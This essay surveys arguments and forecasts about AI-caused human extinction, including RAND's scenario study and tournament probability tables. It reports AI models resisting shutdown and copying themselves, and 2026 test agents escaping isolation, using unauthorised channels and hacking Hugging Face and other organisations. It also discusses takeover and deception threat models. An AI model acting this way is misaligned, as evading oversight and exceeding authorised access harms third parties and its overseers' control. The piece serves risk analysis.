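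The philosopher John Hawthorne and his co-authors use a shorter, two-premise version of the argument to list the ways humanity might survive. Scientific barriers might keep AI from becoming powerful enough, or people might ban the research. If neither happens, powerful AI systems might have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable any systems with goals that would.

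### Can anyone build a capable enough agent?

The psychologist Steven Pinker objects to treating intelligence as a quantity of power that increases from animals to people to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and it can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander replies that his argument doesn't depend on the view Pinker rejects. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will surpass people.

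Pinker's point about experiments is a good reason to doubt that an AI could invent an unfamiliar weapon that works the first time, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could use existing human knowledge better than any person can. Alexander's trend doesn't prove that progress will continue past the human level, but Pinker would need a reason to think it will stop near that level.

Other critics mainly dispute the timing. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI industry, thinks recent warnings exaggerate what AI is likely to do soon, according to Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*. Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told Broad and Metz in *AI could possibly end humanity* that "we are very far away" and that he would worry much more about an escaped virus. Even if both are right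 about the next few years, they may not be right about the next fifty.

### Where would the wrong goals come from?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers grow an AI more than they design it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system's behaviour scores well, and nobody can reliably read the system's goals from those numbers. Many goals could produce the same good behaviour during training but very different behaviour afterwards.

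They compare this with evolution. Our ancestors evolved to like sweet food because sugar gave them energy, and people now make sweeteners that provide almost no energy. Once people had more options, they still liked sweetness even when it no longer served its original purpose.

Some laboratory evidence supports this premise. According to Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, AI models in experiments have learned to seek power and have taken steps to avoid being shut down, such as trying to copy themselves to another server. The Korea Times' *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026), however, cites independent evaluations in which newer models often did better than older ones on safety tests. That is encouraging, but a capable system might behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that success with weak systems is good evidence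 about the first system strong enough to escape control, because nobody would get a second try with it.

Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, criticizes the use of words such as "thinking" and "understanding" for computer processes that are very unlike ours (*No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Her warning is useful because people can easily imagine human resentment or ambition in a machine that has neither. But the argument depends only on a system that keeps finding ways towards some outcome, as a chess program does without wanting anything in the human sense.

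A person could also supply the bad goal. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argues that any harm a rogue AI could do is far more likely to come much earlier, from a "rogue human" using AI. That seems right for most catastrophes but is less convincing for extinction, because so few people want everyone dead. A misaligned AI would be dangerous even if no such person ever used it.

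### Why would people be in the way?

An agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't reach the goal once it is off. Most goals also become easier to reach with more energy, materials and computers, and people are already using these. In Nick Bostrom's best-known example, an AI told to make as many paper clips as possible eventually turns the whole Earth into paper clip factories (retold in the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk*, 2026).

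Yudkowsky and Soares add that few of the goals an AI might end up pursuing would be best achieved by keeping eight billion people alive and healthy. People could also build a second superintelligence, which would give the first a further reason to stop them.

In the same article, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher who advises OpenAI on extreme risks, dismisses such arguments as enticing science fiction. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that extinction by a rogue AI depends on dubious assumptions about how life, intelligence, technology and society develop over the long term. Others accept that AI may take control but doubt it would kill everyone. They imagine AI systems keeping people as pets, or people slowly handing over decisions until they no longer understand their own future.

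This argument has a gap, because an obstacle isn't always worth removing. Deceiving or ignoring people might be easier for an AI than fighting them. The argument that AI would cause extinction is stronger if the AI's goal can never be completed, as in the paper clip example, because the AI would eventually need whatever resources people had left.

### Could it win?

Nobody can describe in detail how an AI would defeat humanity. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 over these risks, wrote that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". Yudkowsky and Soares argue that no one needs the details. We can predict that a strong chess program will beat almost any human player without being able to predict its moves. They also imagine the Aztecs seeing the first Spanish ships, with no idea that guns were possible.

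Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technology at the research organisation RAND Corporation, rejects this way of reasoning. According to the Los Angeles Times column that also presents Mitchell's objection, he thinks predictions of extinction by AI are "better understood as prophecies" because they all make critical assumptions that no one can test.

We can reasonably expect the better chess player to win without knowing how. But chess players start with equal pieces, while an AI would start with no power stations, mines, armies or chip factories. Greater intelligence is less decisive when humans control these resources and can shut the AI down. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI could get these things by persuading, paying or deceiving the people who have them.

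People may also give up their advantage willingly, and if they did so gradually, an AI might never have to win a conflict with them. David Krueger, who runs a nonprofit that works on large-scale AI risks, says in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) that "we are handing over more and more power" as AI automates the economy. In Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, one expert describes this "gradual disempowerment" as an alternative to the sudden takeover in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and thinks disempowerment and extinction by one route or the other are more likely than not.

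### What RAND tested

Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon studied the last premise most closely in RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025). They asked whether an AI could kill everyone and left aside whether it would try. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer explains that they began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They expected people to be too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered for AI to wipe out, and then tried to disprove the hypothesis using three scenarios.

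Each scenario involves a weak point that something other than an AI could also hit.

| Means | What it would attack | What else could hit it | RAND's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Cities and then sunlight | A war that starts with a false alarm | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction |
| Pathogens | Health | A natural epidemic or laboratory escape | Unclear how likely, but possible |
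| Powerful warming gases | A climate people can live in | Ordinary global warming, to a much smaller degree | A true extinction threat, but unclear how AI would help |

For nuclear weapons, the team considered an AI that governments had built into their launch decisions, one that deceived the people in charge, and one that took control of the weapons without permission. They judged that existing safeguards would stop an AI from causing extinction in any of these ways. Vermeer adds that even if an AI launched all of the roughly 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive, because the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs and there aren't enough warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

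The team was less reassuring about disease. It thought engineered pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone they infected, but that some communities would isolate themselves. The AI would need some other way to reach those communities while the people who ran its power stations and data centres were dying. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team's conclusion that "we cannot rule out the possibility".

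The warming scenario came closest to refuting the hypothesis, and the team called it a "potential falsification." Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries or longer. Vermeer writes that releasing a smaller mass of these gases than the mass of plastic people make each year could make everywhere on Earth too hot to live in. An attacker would have to produce this enormous quantity without anyone stopping it, but a human group with enough factories could attempt that without AI.

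In all three scenarios, the AI would need four things:

- the goal of causing extinction;
- control of key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection;
- the ability to keep operating without human maintenance.

Vermeer concludes that an AI without all four would fail, and that none of the scenarios could cause extinction by accident. But he also thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps by accident.

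The RAND hypothesis sets a demanding standard of proof. A scenario can be quite likely without being conclusive, so failing to find a conclusive one is weak evidence of how large the risk is. Testing the methods separately also makes the AI's task look harder because, as the team acknowledges, a capable adversary might combine them.

Suppose one attack leaves 1 person in 10,000 alive, or about 830,000 people. If a second attack of a different kind killed the same proportion of the survivors, only 83 people would be left. This calculation overstates the advantage of combining attacks, because people who escaped the first on a remote island would probably be hard to reach with the second.

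### An AI that doesn't need to hurry

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these risks, replied a month later in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. Its main objection is that conquerors seldom take power by killing everyone. In May 1940, the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. The same share of today's world population is about a million people. The Observatory argues that once an AI was in control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

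The Observatory also asks why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods that people have thought of, and suggests that it could hire people for physical work. In RAND's scenarios, the AI fails if its attack kills the people who maintain it before it can operate without them. An AI in control could keep those workers alive until robots had replaced them.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes a fictional story with a similar order of events. The AI first makes people depend on it, and they die out only once it no longer needs them. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by a group of forecasters, AI systems push people aside and exterminate them some years later.

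The Rotterdam example is weaker than it looks. The German army was already deep inside the Netherlands and had threatened to bomb another city. The Dutch also expected most of their people to survive an occupation. People who knew that surrender meant extinction would have much less reason to give up, although an AI wouldn't have to tell them that it did.

RAND could answer that the Observatory has added a step, since the AI must first take control of the world. Vermeer's complaint about untestable assumptions applies to that step at least as much as to killing everyone. The AI must also keep control, and if people had even a 1 percent chance of regaining it each year, they would probably do so within a century. Waiting helps the AI only if its control is close to perfect or if people grow weaker over time.

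Even so, the Observatory's objection seriously limits what the RAND study can show. The study is good evidence that an AI would struggle to kill everyone while people still ran the world, but weak evidence about what would happen after they stopped, when the AI would no longer need to hide from people or depend on them.

By then, the AI might not need to intend extinction to cause it, either. The RAND team argued that nobody could overheat the planet unintentionally, because doing so would take so much deliberate concealment. An AI in control would not need to conceal anything. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that its power plants and computers might release enough heat to make the Earth uninhabitable, killing people as a side effect.

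A rough calculation shows the scale this would need. A planet gives off heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so the extra heat needed to warm it by w degrees is

H = S × [((T + w) ÷ T)^4 − 1].

S is the sunlight the Earth absorbs, about 120,000 terawatts, and T is the temperature at which it radiates heat to space, about 255 degrees above absolute zero. For 50 °C of warming, H is roughly 125,000 terawatts, or 6,000 times current human energy use. Energy use would take nearly 300 years to reach that level if it grew by 3 percent a year, but less than 13 if machines doubled it every year. This leaves out changes in clouds, ice and water vapour, which would probably make the warming worse. So this kind of extinction requires either explosive growth or centuries of control, and people would see it coming.

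RAND researchers have since considered cases closer to the Observatory's. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) warns that millions of robots may one day be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries", and includes a misaligned AI among the possible attackers. It recommends using specialised robots rather than general-purpose ones, and setting security requirements before robots become widespread. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise in which participants, acting as senior US officials, responded to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Neither study estimates the chance of extinction, but both treat loss of control as something governments should prepare for.

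### What AI agents did in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got around the controls meant to isolate them, reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. Rafizadeh's *AI* summarises OpenAI's disclosure that the agents had communicated through unauthorised channels. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI didn't find out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report.

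The Los Angeles Times article that quotes Krueger reports that 700 agents took part in the attack. According to Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation*, they coordinated to exploit the site's security gaps "in pursuit of a testing goal".

This supports the premise about unintended goals, because hundreds of agents worked together against a real company that had no part in their assignment, which OpenAI had not asked them to do. It also shows how an ordinary goal, in this case doing well in a test, can lead to a harmful step. But it is no evidence that the agents wanted to harm anyone, let alone cause human extinction, and their goal didn't require anyone to die.

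Critics blame OpenAI more than the agents. The Los Angeles Times column notes that the company had deliberately turned off safeguards for the test, and Mitchell blames "the humans who failed at engineering safe testing conditions". The Korea Times reports that later analyses found oversight and engineering flaws, not mysterious new abilities, and recommends familiar remedies such as better isolation and constant monitoring.

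They are probably right about the cause, and better engineering might well have prevented this incident. A careless test gave the agents the chance to attack Hugging Face, but they chose to do it. The same carelessness with a less capable system would have done little harm. If developers keep making such mistakes, the danger will depend increasingly on what the next system does with the opportunity.

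Other incidents followed. Anadolu Agency reported that on 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused other training and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters later reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. These cases make it harder to treat the earlier July incident as an isolated case, but the known damage was to computer systems.

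An increase in such attacks wouldn't by itself show that AI agents were becoming less obedient. Suppose an older model completed attacks on targets outside its assignment in 5 percent of test runs, and a newer model did so in 20 percent.

That rise would be worrying, but it would have two possible explanations. The share of completed attacks is

completed attacks = share of runs with an attempt × chance that an attempt succeeds.

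The newer model may have been better at hacking than the older one, or it may have tried more often. Greater skill and less obedience would both make a system more dangerous, but they would need different remedies.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, published months before the July break-in, concluded that current systems can't cause humanity to lose control. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says that for that to change, AI would need to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, getting access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

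The July agents evaded oversight and reached a real system, and OpenAI did not trace the attack to them until a week after it ended. They did not show that they could pursue a plan for months or support themselves without OpenAI's computers. For now, Broad and Metz write, a company whose AI goes rogue can shut it off, though some experts worry that future systems will resist.

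## What do the probability estimates say about accidents and adversaries?

In most published estimates, AI is the most likely cause of human extinction over the next century or so, and natural disasters are far less likely. Forecasters agree much less about the size of the AI risk. Either accidents or adversaries can look more dangerous in their figures, depending on whether readers classify an AI catastrophe by how it starts or by how it kills everyone.

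### Who made the estimates

The median participant in the 2008 Oxford conference survey gave a 5 percent chance that weapons based on nanotechnology (machines on the scale of molecules) would cause extinction by 2100, ten times the 0.5 percent chance given for a nanotechnology accident. This is a rare case of the same people judging a weapon and an accident that involve the same technology. Bostrom had ranked the two in the same order in 2002, but he also helped run the survey, so his ranking and the survey results aren't fully independent.

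Toby Ord's figures in *The Precipice* are one philosopher's judgements. They run to 2120 and measure existential catastrophe, not only extinction.

The largest exercise was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events a year or two ahead. They made forecasts, explained them to their teams, tried to persuade each other and then revised their numbers. A global catastrophe meant that more than 10 percent of humans died within five years. Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 were left, so some of these "extinctions" could leave enough people for the population to recover.

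Surveys of AI researchers include many more people but require much less thought from each. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a survey of 2,778 people who had published AI research, in which between 37.8 and 51.4 percent, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports a survey from December 2024 in which the median researcher gave a 10 percent chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment. A quarter gave 1 percent or less, and a quarter gave 25 percent or more.

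The newest figures come from two other projects by the Forecasting Research Institute, and they are for catastrophe rather than extinction. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of the institute's expert panel in May and June 2026. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the panel's overall estimate of the AI risk and introduces AIRO, a dashboard of forecasts made by AI models. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, lists some of AIRO's first results.

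| Date | Respondents | Outcome | By | AI | Nuclear war | Engineered disease | All causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Conference participants | Extinction | 2100 | 5% | 1% | 2% | 19% |
| 2020 | Ord | Existential catastrophe | 2120 | 10% | 0.1% | 3.3% | 17% |
| 2022 | Tournament superforecasters | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | 0.074% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 2022 | Tournament experts in each subject | Extinction | 2100 | 3% | 0.55% | 1% | 6% |
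| 2024 | AI researchers | Existential catastrophe (extinction or extreme disempowerment) | – | 10% | – | – | – |
| 2026 | Expert panel | Global catastrophe | 2050 | 2% | – | – | – |
| 2026 | AIRO's AI models | Global catastrophe | 2050 | Under 5% | – | – | 8.5% |

All group estimates are medians. The tournament's disease estimates come from a separate survey conducted afterwards, because the institute's funders worried that a long discussion of pathogens might spread dangerous information.

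The superforecasters' extinction figures for natural causes, including disease, add up to about 0.006 percent, which is below the limit of roughly 0.01 percent a century inferred from humanity's two million years of survival. None of the figures in the table has an independent check of this kind. Barrett and colleagues' fault tree can't serve as one for nuclear war because it estimates mistaken launches, not deaths.

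The estimates also depend heavily on how a catastrophe is defined. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes an MIT study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The institute's panel gave 0.3 percent for the same year. The MIT study counted a million deaths, losses of $100 billion or severe damage to democracy or privacy as a catastrophe, while the panel's threshold is more than 800 million deaths. The panel's median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI event would kill 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050.

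### Which column does AI belong in?

A catastrophe caused by a misaligned AI starts as an accident, in the everyday sense, but an adversary carries out its final stage. An engineered pandemic can start with an adversary's deliberate release of a pathogen, which then spreads without anyone directing it.

The next table regroups Ord's and the superforecasters' figures and adds the separate risks together, which is accurate enough when they are small. It counts every engineered pandemic as deliberate and every nuclear war as an accident.

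| How to group them | Ord: accidents | Ord: adversaries | Superforecasters: accidents | Superforecasters: adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By origin | 10.1% | 3.3% | 0.46% | 0.01% |
| By endgame | 3.4% | 10% | 0.09% | 0.38% |
| An adversary at either stage | 0.1% | 13.3% | 0.08% | 0.39% |

When risks are classified by origin, accidents are three times as likely as adversaries to cause extinction in Ord's figures, and more than forty times as likely in the superforecasters'. When they are classified by endgame, adversaries are three or four times as likely as accidents in both sets. The AI estimate is so much larger than the others that whichever category includes AI has the higher total, so these totals mostly reflect what people think of AI.

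How AI is classified matters less in the 2008 survey, because the survey includes another large risk. Deliberate causes lead slightly even if AI counts as an accident. Nanotechnology weapons and engineered pandemics add up to 7 percent, while AI and nanotechnology accidents add up to 5.5 percent.

The other assumptions matter less. None of the nuclear forecasts distinguishes a war started by a false alarm from one a government chooses, and the tournament's figure also includes nuclear terrorism. Even if nuclear war were counted as adversarial, accidents would still account for much more of the risk when it is classified by origin. The forecasts for engineered disease don't distinguish laboratory escapes from attacks either. If half of Ord's 3.3 percent came from escapes, his figure for deliberate origins would fall to less than 2 percent.

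The AI figures may also include more than misaligned AI. Ord estimated the risk from unaligned AI specifically, but the tournament asked whether AI would cause extinction, so a forecaster could have included a person using AI to kill everyone. Some members of the 2026 panel thought AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it. Others thought the main non-AI dangers were substantial risks on their own. If a false warning from an AI system led to nuclear war, the first group might count it as an AI catastrophe and the second as a nuclear one.

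### From catastrophe to extinction

The tournament is especially useful because it has separate forecasts for catastrophe and extinction. In the formula p = c × g × e, the forecast of a global catastrophe is c × g and the forecast of extinction is p. Dividing one by the other gives the chance that a catastrophe kills everyone:

e = p ÷ (c × g).

In the superforecasters' estimates, that ratio is 0.074 ÷ 4, or about 1.9 percent, for nuclear war by 2100, and 0.38 ÷ 2.13, or about 18 percent, for AI. The AI forecasts below come from a summary Hadshar wrote with the institute.

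| Group and date | Nuclear catastrophe | Nuclear extinction | e, nuclear | AI catastrophe | AI extinction | e, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2030 | 0.5% | 0.001% | 0.2% | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 1% |
| Superforecasters, 2050 | 1.83% | 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.73% | 0.03% | 4% |
| Superforecasters, 2100 | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Experts, 2030 | 1% | 0.02% | 2% | 0.35% | 0.02% | 6% |
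| Experts, 2050 | 3.4% | 0.12% | 3.5% | 5% | 1.1% | 22% |
| Experts, 2100 | 8% | 0.55% | 6.9% | 12% | 3% | 25% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to cause a global catastrophe by 2100, but that AI was five times as likely to cause extinction. For 2050, they also thought nuclear war was more likely to cause a catastrophe and AI more likely to cause extinction. For 2030, they thought nuclear war was more likely to cause either.

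For 2100, the experts ranked AI above nuclear weapons as a cause of both catastrophe and extinction, so their order doesn't reverse. They thought AI 1.5 times as likely to cause a catastrophe and more than five times as likely to cause extinction. For 2030, they thought a nuclear catastrophe nearly three times as likely as an AI one, but gave the two the same chance of causing extinction.

In every row, an AI catastrophe is about three to ten times as likely as a nuclear one to end in extinction. The pattern is more extreme in the 2008 survey, whose participants gave a 10 percent chance that nuclear wars would kill at least a billion people and a 1 percent chance that they would kill everyone. For AI, both figures were 5 percent, as if an AI that killed a billion people would be certain to kill everyone.

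The superforecasters also thought natural pathogens slightly more likely than engineered ones to cause a catastrophe, at 1 percent against 0.8 percent. But they again reversed the order for extinction, putting engineered pathogens at 0.01 percent and natural ones at 0.0018 percent. By these estimates, an engineered disease that caused a catastrophe would be about seven times as likely as a natural one to kill everyone.

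An undirected disaster can also have a high e. For natural disasters other than disease, the superforecasters gave a 0.05 percent chance of catastrophe and a 0.0043 percent chance of extinction. That makes e almost 9 percent, well above their figure for nuclear war, probably because it takes an enormous asteroid or eruption to kill a tenth of humanity, and some events of that size would be close to killing everyone.

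These ratios also show what the two groups disagreed about. For nuclear war, the experts' forecast of catastrophe was twice the superforecasters', but their e was almost four times as high. This is consistent with the institute's suggestion that the groups differed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war. For AI, the experts' forecast of catastrophe was more than five times as high, while their e was only 1.4 times as high. The two groups mostly disagreed about whether an AI catastrophe would happen, and much less about how deadly it would be.

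In the tournament teams' written arguments, those who doubted that AI could cause extinction argued that millions of people live in very remote places and that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them. Others replied that an AI might do it anyway, for example to prevent a shutdown, or that AI systems might fight each other for resources and kill people in the process.

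### Why the ratio is only a rough guide

The person with the median forecast for catastrophe may not be the person with the median forecast for extinction. Suppose three people give 1, 4 and 10 percent for catastrophe, and 0.5, 0.04 and 2 percent for extinction. Their ratios of extinction to catastrophe are 50, 1 and 20 percent, so the median ratio is 20 percent. Dividing the median forecasts gives 0.5 ÷ 4, or 12.5 percent, which matches none of their ratios. For its 2026 panel, the institute calculated each person's ratio first, but the ratio was AI's share of all catastrophic risk.

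The superforecasters' median estimates of the extinction risk from AI, nuclear war, disease and natural disasters add up to about 0.47 percent, less than half of the 1 percent they gave for all causes. They may have been thinking of other dangers, or the gap may arise because the medians for separate risks don't necessarily add up to the median for the total.

The superforecasters' e for nuclear war also rises ninefold between 2030 and 2100. A rising e makes sense for AI, because later systems should be more capable. The rise for nuclear war is harder to explain, since the same group expected the number of warheads to grow only from 12,900 in 2030 to 13,500 in 2040. Arsenals could grow much more after 2040, but people may just be bad at telling a 1 in 100,000 chance from a 1 in 10,000 chance.

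The 16 superforecasters who were best at predicting other people's answers gave a 1.82 percent chance of an AI catastrophe, close to the full group's figure, but only a 0.088 percent chance of extinction from AI. Their ratio of extinction to catastrophe, e, is about 5 percent, compared with 18 percent for the full group. That is still higher than the full group's e for nuclear war, but by a much smaller margin.

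### How much do the forecasters know?

Only 13 of the tournament's experts specialized in nuclear risk, and about 30 in AI. These specialists were also unusual. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, according to readers' comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. One commenter suspected that specialists willing to spend months debating existential risks with strangers were more open to unusual ideas than their colleagues.

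People who gave high figures for one risk also tended to give high figures for the others. This may partly reflect temperament, which would make the ratios more trustworthy than the forecasts. If a pessimist doubles every estimate, e stays the same. This reasoning applies best to the superforecasters, because the same 88 people answered the questions on both AI and nuclear war. The experts' two ratios come from different specialists, so a difference in temperament between AI researchers and nuclear researchers could distort the comparison.

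The wording of a question can matter even more than temperament. When the institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, gave extinction estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. One of the institute's employees thought the tournament's participants would be less affected, since experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but even a much weaker effect could move a forecast from 3 percent to 0.03 percent.

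Nobody can check a forecast of extinction, because nobody would be alive to see it come true. Before the tournament, its designers, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly, because feedback arrives slowly and good substitutes for long-run outcomes are hard to find. They rewarded people partly for predicting what other participants would forecast. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of risk, but superforecasters often know each other and may just have been good at predicting their friends' forecasts.

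Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, although the organisers paid people for persuasive arguments. The institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. In its *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent and the sceptical group at 0.12 percent, a more than 160-fold difference.

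The median also doesn't show how much individuals differ about the order of the risks. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* examines the spread of the tournament's forecasts. Among the nonzero forecasts, the most optimistic ones for nuclear extinction (the fifth percentile) were about seven times as high as the most optimistic ones for AI.

### What happened to the short-term forecasts

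By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's questions had been resolved. Both groups had badly underestimated progress in AI. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance, and the experts 8.6 percent, to an AI system reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when one did. Across this and three other tests of AI, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and the experts 24.6 percent.

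This doesn't show that the experts were right about extinction. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither beat a formula that continued existing trends. People's accuracy on these questions was almost unrelated to how likely they thought extinction was. An expert can also correctly predict how fast AI will improve and still be wrong about what it will do.

The superforecasters' AI figures may have been too low by their own reasoning. After the tournament, many of them answered a further question that assumed AI able to replace human workers would exist by 2070. Under that assumption, their median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent. If their forecast of an AI catastrophe rose by the same factor, it would go from 2.13 to about 9 percent, more than twice their figure for nuclear war. AI would then lead for both catastrophe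 and extinction.

The 2026 panel also thought the risk depends on how fast AI progresses. Its median expert gave a 2 percent chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 if progress is slow up to 2030, and a 10 percent chance if it is rapid, with AI matching the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The median expert attributed about 30 percent of all catastrophic risk to AI in the slow case and two-thirds in the rapid case.

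### Numbers that governments can't check

*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that such figures make vague intuitions look like measurements. If two people announced an 80 percent chance that aliens would land within ten years, a government would ask for their evidence before acting. The essay, reissued in 2026, applies the same standard to AI extinction and argues that governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Its writers don't object to forecasting in general, and one of them advises the institute's expert panel.

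Their criticism is strongest against a single figure such as 10 percent. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, recently put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above that, and Harford asks what a sensible estimate would look like. He sees more promise in AIRO's forecasts of smaller disasters, such as a thousand deaths, because people will be able to check them. The criticism is weaker against comparisons between risks. A government that refuses to use any of these numbers must still decide how much to spend on asteroids, nuclear weapons and AI, and that decision implies some view of which is worse.

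RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), the first assessment for the US government under the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, tried to compare the risks without relying on probabilities. Willis and colleagues argued that there is too little evidence for reliable estimates, because AI has no precedent, super-eruptions are rare and ancient, and scientists poorly understand the processes behind extreme climate change. The team would have little confidence in an estimate from any source, including experts. They also argued that the risks come from such different processes that comparing them by probability would hide more than it revealed.

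Instead, they described how each catastrophe could unfold, what it would do, how good the evidence was and where people could intervene. They still gave numbers where they had a basis for them, such as about one super-eruption every 15,000 years. They noted that published estimates of the probability of nuclear war this century range from negligible to more than 80 percent.

They were more willing to say whether each risk was rising or falling. Over the next decade, they expected the natural risks from asteroids, comets and supervolcanoes to stay the same or fall. They thought the risks from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change were rising because of human activity. The AI risk also seemed to be rising, but they were too uncertain to say by how much. These trends don't distinguish accidents from adversaries, since human activity can increase the risk from both.

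Willis and colleagues had medium confidence in what is known about recovering from a catastrophe, because people have done it before, but low confidence in what is known about how a catastrophe would lead to extinction. They added that low confidence doesn't mean low probability. The tournament's estimates of e, 1.9 percent for nuclear war and 18 percent for AI, are therefore guesses about the part of the problem that researchers understand least.
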